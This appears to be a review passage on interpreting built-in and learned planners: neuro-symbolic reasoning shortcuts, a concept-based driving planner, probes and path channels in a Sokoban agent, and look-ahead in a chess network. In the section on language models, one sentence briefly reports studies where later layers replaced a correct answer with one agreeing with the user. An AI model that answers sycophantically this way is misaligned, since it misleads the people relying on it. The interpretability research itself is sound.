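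- An entropy term encourages the network to use all the labels equally often.
- Concept labels give it the correct digit in some cases.

The table shows the concepts' F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. Marconato and colleagues treat a score below 95 as a typical sign of a shortcut.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
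| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any remedy, the scores for the sums were 85.1, 99.3 and 98.1, so a developer who looked only at the answers could have missed the problem. The Semantic Loss responded worst to the combined remedies. Marconato and colleagues suspect that the cause is its extra neural layer, which predicts the answer directly and does not have to use the rules. Step 4 of the inspection procedure checks for this kind of bypass.

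Training networks on two tasks that use the same concepts was more reliable. Networks trained only to add a few pairs of digits had a concept score of about zero, and those trained only to multiply them scored between 37.6 and 78.1. Networks trained to do both scored above 98 with all three methods. A wrong label that preserves the sum usually changes the product. This remedy needs no concept labels, but the developer has to find a second task that depends on the same concepts.

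Results on real driving scenes were less clear. The BDD-OIA dataset describes each scene with 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the road is clear, and the system has to choose among four actions. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions but only 39.4 on the concepts. Adding concept labels to the training raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. A network trained only on concept labels, with the rules added afterwards, scored 60.3 on the concepts and 64.8 on the actions. Joint training with concept labels thus gave better actions than separate training, with concepts of about the same quality. Since the concept scores were so close, the remaining concept errors are probably due to difficult images and poor labels as well as shortcuts.

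*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, concludes that shortcuts arise naturally in research benchmarks but that their frequency in real applications is hard to estimate. It also presents a proof that even unlimited data cannot identify the correct concepts if different combinations lead to the same answer and the network is flexible enough to learn any of them.

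According to the same introduction, shortcuts matter when someone reads or reuses the concepts, but not when the user needs only accurate answers that obey the rules. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights stops the car correctly, but its labels are wrong. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will then fail to stop for pedestrians.

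*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) adds that shortcuts interfere with debugging and with correcting a concept by hand. In the car example, a person who saw the false report and switched off "red light" would remove the only reason to stop.

Recent work looks for shortcuts in the rules and for remedies that need fewer labels. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. The car's rule, for example, stays the same if we exchange "pedestrian" and "red light". A developer can look for such symmetries before training. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes predictors based on prototypes, which are examples of what each concept looks like. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* needs only one labelled image per digit, and then favours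 the assignment in which the other images match these examples. This should work well for concepts whose images look alike, such as digits, but much less well for obstacles, which can look very different from one another.

### A driving planner tested with people

Correct concepts help with inspection only if people can draw the right conclusions from them. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tested this on a real car with a safety driver. Their planner generated 146 candidate trajectories, a network scored each by how closely it resembled human driving, and the car followed the highest-scoring one.

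The researchers replaced the last layer of the scoring network with a classifier for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A new final layer computed the score from the classifier's output alone. They trained the classifier on labelled scenes, trained the final layer to choose the same trajectory as the original planner, and left the rest of the network unchanged. In simulation, the new version, CW-Net, drove as well as the original, with differences of less than 1%. A screen in the car displayed the concepts as percentages.

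Kenny and colleagues describe three situations in which the display changed the driver's mind:

- The car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up area. The driver blamed the area, but the display indicated "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked cars, the percentage fell and the car set off.
- The car repeatedly braked next to a traffic cone. The display indicated "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still braked in the same place.
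- The car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious and started the tests at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the planner had ignored the cyclist and chosen trajectories that would have hit them. A separate set of safety rules had stopped the car.

The cyclist case is the best evidence that such a display can be useful, because the car's behaviour showed no sign of the danger. The parked-car case is weaker evidence because it used a variant in which the classifier ran beside the original scoring layer and had no effect on the driving, so a high percentage was not necessarily why the car stopped.

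The researchers then showed videos of the three situations to 120 people online. One group saw CW-Net's explanation, and the other read only that the car had learned from human demonstrations. Both groups rated their agreement with the driver's first, mistaken explanation from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 without it, a large and statistically significant difference.

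This result shows that the explanations persuaded people to abandon a wrong belief. Kenny and colleagues did not ask whether people had adopted a correct one, because they thought that asking for agreement with the new explanation would be too leading. This gap matters because people also responded to a wrong explanation in a fourth situation, which was left out of the results. The car braked for no apparent reason, the display again indicated a stopped vehicle, and the explanation again had a significant effect on the ratings. Further analysis showed that the real cause was a fault in the part that generated the trajectories.

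Concept detection was also inaccurate. On held-out data, mean accuracy was 54% and mean precision was 23%, so most of the reported concepts were false alarms. Precision was 20% for "approaching stopped vehicle" and 10% for "close to another vehicle", the two concepts that had corrected the driver. Kenny and colleagues argue that a poorly detected concept is still informative, because it may show what the planner cannot distinguish. This was true of the cyclist, but establishing it took a separate analysis. A low percentage could also mean that the classifier had missed something the rest of the network had detected.

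CW-Net's final layer nevertheless ranked the trajectories with 94% to 95% accuracy. It received graded numbers rather than yes-or-no values, and these probably carried information about the trajectories that the concept names do not describe. If so, the concepts determined the choice, as the researchers say, but their names explain only part of it.

In the road tests, the researchers changed the scene but did not directly change the concepts. Removing the cone showed that it had not caused the braking, but did not prove that "approaching stopped vehicle" had. A direct test would set that concept to zero as the car reached the same place and check whether the planner still chose to stop.

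### Claims that still need a test

An expert may be unable to explain a network's behaviour even with access to its internal quantities. When Lee and colleagues compared the VIN with their gated network, they noticed that the VIN did unusually well with the turning robot. A preliminary analysis of the VIN's weights and rewards did not explain why, although these quantities are supposed to make a VIN readable. Tamar and colleagues published a clear reward map, but it came from only one grid.

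*Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* partly supports its claim, because the learned costs and dynamics often matched the expert's, though only in simple systems with known equations. The experiments did not test whether changing a learned cost would change behaviour as predicted, or whether engineers could use the learned quantities to solve a problem.

Hartmann and Naghizadeh measure how often the cars fail, but do not test whether an engineer can trace a particular failure to its cause.

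Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could plant known faults in the driving system, such as a misplaced road boundary, a wrong cost weight or a damaged encoder, and give engineers recordings of the resulting crashes. Half of the engineers would also see the controller's inputs. If that half identified more of the faults than the others, the claim would have direct support. Damage to the encoder would be the hardest case, because engineers could see from the controller's inputs that a target was wrong but not why.

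## Networks that learn to plan with no planner built in

Some networks learn to plan during ordinary training, with no planner in their design. Researchers have found the plans in the networks' activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. If such plans were easy for anyone to find in any network, ease of inspection would be a weak reason to build a planner in. The best-studied networks that learned to plan this way are an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a network that plays chess.

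### The Sokoban agent

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Like a gated path planning network, it uses convolutions to update a memory for each cell of the grid. The most studied version has three such layers and runs all of them three times before each action. Each run is called a tick. The memory carries over to the next action, so the agent can continue an unfinished computation while it moves. The agent's training is model-free, meaning it learns from rewards alone, without a model of the game or any search.

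Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with other networks, including three with planning structure. I2A simulates future steps with a learned model, ATreeC is a close relative of TreeQN, and the third is a value iteration network (VIN). The table gives the share of unseen Sokoban levels that each network solved:

| Network | Planning structure | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
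| DRC | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | None | 14% | 96% |
| Convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulated futures | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a grid | None | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Value iteration | 12% | 56% |

The Sokoban comparison puts the VIN at a disadvantage because a VIN gives one value to each cell, while a Sokoban state includes the positions of the player and four boxes. On a 32×32 navigation grid, where a cell does describe the state, the built-in planner made early learning much faster. The VIN succeeded in 80% of cases after a million steps and the DRC in only 30%. After ten million steps, the VIN was slightly behind, at 97% to the DRC's 99%.

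The DRC behaved like a planner in other ways too. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers made it wait for up to ten steps before its first move, it solved about 5% more of a harder set of levels, while a simple LSTM did not improve. Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour alone. But a large collection of rules of thumb might behave the same way, so later researchers looked inside the network.

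### Finding the plan with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, started by guessing that the agent might store its plan by recording, for each cell, the direction from which the player will next enter it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right or never.

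To test the guess, they trained probes, small classifiers that read a concept from a network's activations. At each cell, their simplest probe takes the 32 activations $g$ of one layer and computes a score for each answer $k$:

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. It has only 160 weights, so it cannot do much planning itself, but it predicted the agent's future moves far better than probes trained on the raw picture of the board. Giving it the activations of the eight neighbouring cells hardly helped, which suggests that the agent stores the plan for each cell at that cell.

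Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board and watched them change. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often for several boxes at once. In some levels the agent first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mostly from examples like these. The evidence that the plans improve with computation is firmer. Across 1,000 episodes in which the agent had to wait for five steps, the probes' predictions grew more accurate during the 15 extra ticks.

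Finally, the researchers intervened on the activations to see whether the agent's behaviour changed as predicted. Adding $w_k$ to the activations at a cell raises the score for answer $k$ by $\lVert w_k\rVert^2$. They built two sets of levels with a short and a long route, one set for walking and the other for pushing a box. In each level, they added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

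| Layer | Walking: probe vectors | Walking: random vectors | Pushing: probe vectors | Pushing: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are strong evidence that the agent uses the plan, especially in the third layer. The box result in the first layer is less convincing, because random vectors of similar size worked in almost a third of cases and their success varied widely. The levels were also artificial, since the researchers designed 25 of each kind by hand and made 200 by rotating and reflecting them.

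### Information that predicts but does not steer

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and tested similar probes on difficult standard levels. Their box probe had an F1 score of 86.4 out of 100 and could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Changing the activations the probe read produced the intended move in 49.3% of cases. The rate was 82.5% on a more lenient test, in which they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that did not obviously ruin the level.

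The probe for the player's own moves also predicted them fairly well, with an F1 score of 72.3. But changing the activations it read produced the intended move in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% on the lenient test. An engineer relying on the F1 score alone would have been wrongly confident that these activations controlled the player.

The same study found why extra time helps. The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Its plans were worse than usual when it started a circle, and they improved faster than usual while it walked. Forcing it to wait six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent had evidently learned to wait until its plan was better before making a push that it could not undo.

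Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the agent compared the values of several plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that it did not carry out an explicit search.

### The algorithm in the weights

A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the DRC's hidden state (32 per layer) by hand, without using probes. They classified 59 as path channels, which store the planned moves of the boxes and the player. In the simplest ones, a strong activation at a cell means that a box there will move in the channel's direction. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later moves, so the agent can plan two different pushes from the same cell.

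The researchers then read the kernels that connect these channels. Suppose a corridor of five cells has a box in cell 2 and a target in cell 5. The "push right" channel should become active in cells 2, 3 and 4. In simplified form, this happens as follows:

1. Kernels that detect boxes and targets activate the channel at cell 2, where the box is, and at cell 4, next to the target.
2. A forward kernel extends the route from cell 2 to cell 3, and a backward kernel extends it from cell 4 to cell 3. Other, weaker kernels let a route turn a corner by activating the channel for another direction.
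3. If cell 3 is a wall, it gets a negative activation. The same kernels spread this along the route in both directions and erase it, so that another route can grow.
4. If two directions compete at one cell, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains active.

Several tests support this account. When the researchers erased the information that the path channels carried over from the previous step, the agent's solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they erased this information from the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they erased it from 37 randomly chosen path channels. In the long-term channels, making the negative activations at obstacles positive stopped the neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85.1% of cases.

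The account also explains the puzzling result for the player's moves. The network did use a plan for the player, and changing the player's path channels directly worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% when using the earlier probe. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probe had also given weight to channels that were only correlated with the moves. The player's channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box, which may be why the walking interventions of Bush and colleagues worked so well.

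The earlier conclusion about search also needs revising, because the agent does hold several partial routes at once and select among them. A route's strength does not measure its length, however. In one test, the researchers planted two unfinished routes in the agent's memory, one of 13 moves and one of 7, each two cells short of completion. The agent chose the longer one. It normally prefers short routes only because they connect first. A built-in shortest-path solver has an explicit total cost for each route, but here the researchers had to work out the mechanism to discover what the agent preferred.

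They recovered most of the method for planning a box's route, but could not interpret 21 of the network's 96 channels. They also cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why a slight change to an obstacle can change the agent's plan for no good reason. The main mechanisms also appeared in four more DRCs trained from other random seeds.

Even this partial account helped repair the agent. It had trained on 10×10 levels, and on much larger ones its routes faded before they connected. Multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve a 40×40 level. (The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix shows the plan stuck in a loop at that setting.) The agent still failed on even larger levels.

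### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search. The network takes one position and gives a probability for each legal move. They chose 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version did not, so that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to solve them. In one example, White gives up a knight, Black has to take it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. A network that looks ahead should represent the rook's move before it plays the knight's.

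The researchers found three kinds of evidence for this:

- They replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered position. At layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move lands had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's own square, the most sensitive other square had an effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to 37%.
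- One attention head, a part of the network that passes information between squares, often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Removing this one connection had an effect at least as large as a cut from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- A probe that was told where the first move lands could predict where the third would land with 92% accuracy. On an untrained copy of the network, such a probe reached only 15%.

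This evidence is limited to difficult puzzles that the network solved, and it does not show the exact algorithm. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, but its look-ahead depends strongly on the position.

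A learned algorithm can also work correctly without determining the output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would output if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer produced the right move but the final output was wrong. The three tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles and on solved ones. The last layers had usually replaced a sacrifice or a check with a quieter move.

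When the researchers weakened the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the look-ahead. The result supports this explanation but does not prove it. In a separate set, the same change also let the network solve 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change must do more than remove an override.

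The full engine found the right moves in these positions when it had enough time to search. The explicit search makes the final choice of move, so it could correct the network. A built-in planner has the same advantage, unless a flexible reader can bypass it.

### Planning inside language models

Evidence from language models is more limited. Taufeeque and colleagues cite studies in which models represented words they would write later, in tasks such as poetry or block stacking. They say these studies explain particular mechanisms, not a complete algorithm. The largest, by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), covers Claude 3.5 Haiku, but each of its explanations holds only for a single prompt, whereas the Sokoban agent's kernels are the same for every level.

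Overrides like those in chess also occur in language models. Sandmann and colleagues point to studies in which a middle layer contained the correct answer but later layers replaced it, for example with one that agreed with the user.

The Sokoban and chess networks were also unusually easy to search for plans, because both keep separate activations for each square of a board. A language model has no board that researchers could use to guess where part of a plan might be. The successes in games are therefore weak evidence that researchers could read a plan in any ordinary network.

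### Built-in and learned planners compared

| | Built-in planner | Learned planner |
|---|---|---|
| What people can read at once | The procedure, its inputs and the resulting plan | Only the network's outputs, such as move probabilities |
| What they must discover | What the inputs represent, and whether the reader uses the plan | Where the plan is, how the network builds it, and whether it decides the action |
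| How they verify the reading | Compare the inputs with the truth, then change the scene and the inputs | Predict future moves, then change activations or weights |
| Human work | Mostly before training, to design the planner, with checks afterwards | Mostly after training, to find and test the mechanism |

The first difference shrinks once researchers have found the mechanism. Anyone can now read a route from the DRC's path channels without a probe, much as they can from a VIN's value map. But a newly trained network may store its plan in different channels. An automatic labelling method, tested against the hand-made labels, found the box and player channels with an F1 score of 73.7, so a person would still have to do part of the search.

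Verification takes similar work whether or not a network has a built-in planner. Inspecting a built-in planner also relies on interventions, and the DRC has passed more of these tests than most of the built-in planners that their developers call interpretable. A hand-written solver needs no tests of the procedure itself, although a VIN does.

The largest difference is the amount of work. The DRC has about 1.3 million weights, and six years passed between its publication and the path-channel account. Leela's network has 109 million, and researchers have only partly described its look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues had to look through the network's 360 attention heads by hand, and identified 78 that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. None of these papers reports the hours spent, so we can't compare this work exactly with the work of designing a planner.

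A probe can detect information that the network does not use, or fail to separate the quantity that matters from others correlated with it. Only interventions can reveal these problems, and even a successful intervention shows an effect only in the situations tested.

A built-in component may not learn the function it is named for, as happened with the puddle-grid planner's "transition model" after end-to-end training. No part of the DRC was labelled a transition model, but researchers found kernels in it that correctly shift a planned route by one cell in the direction of the push.
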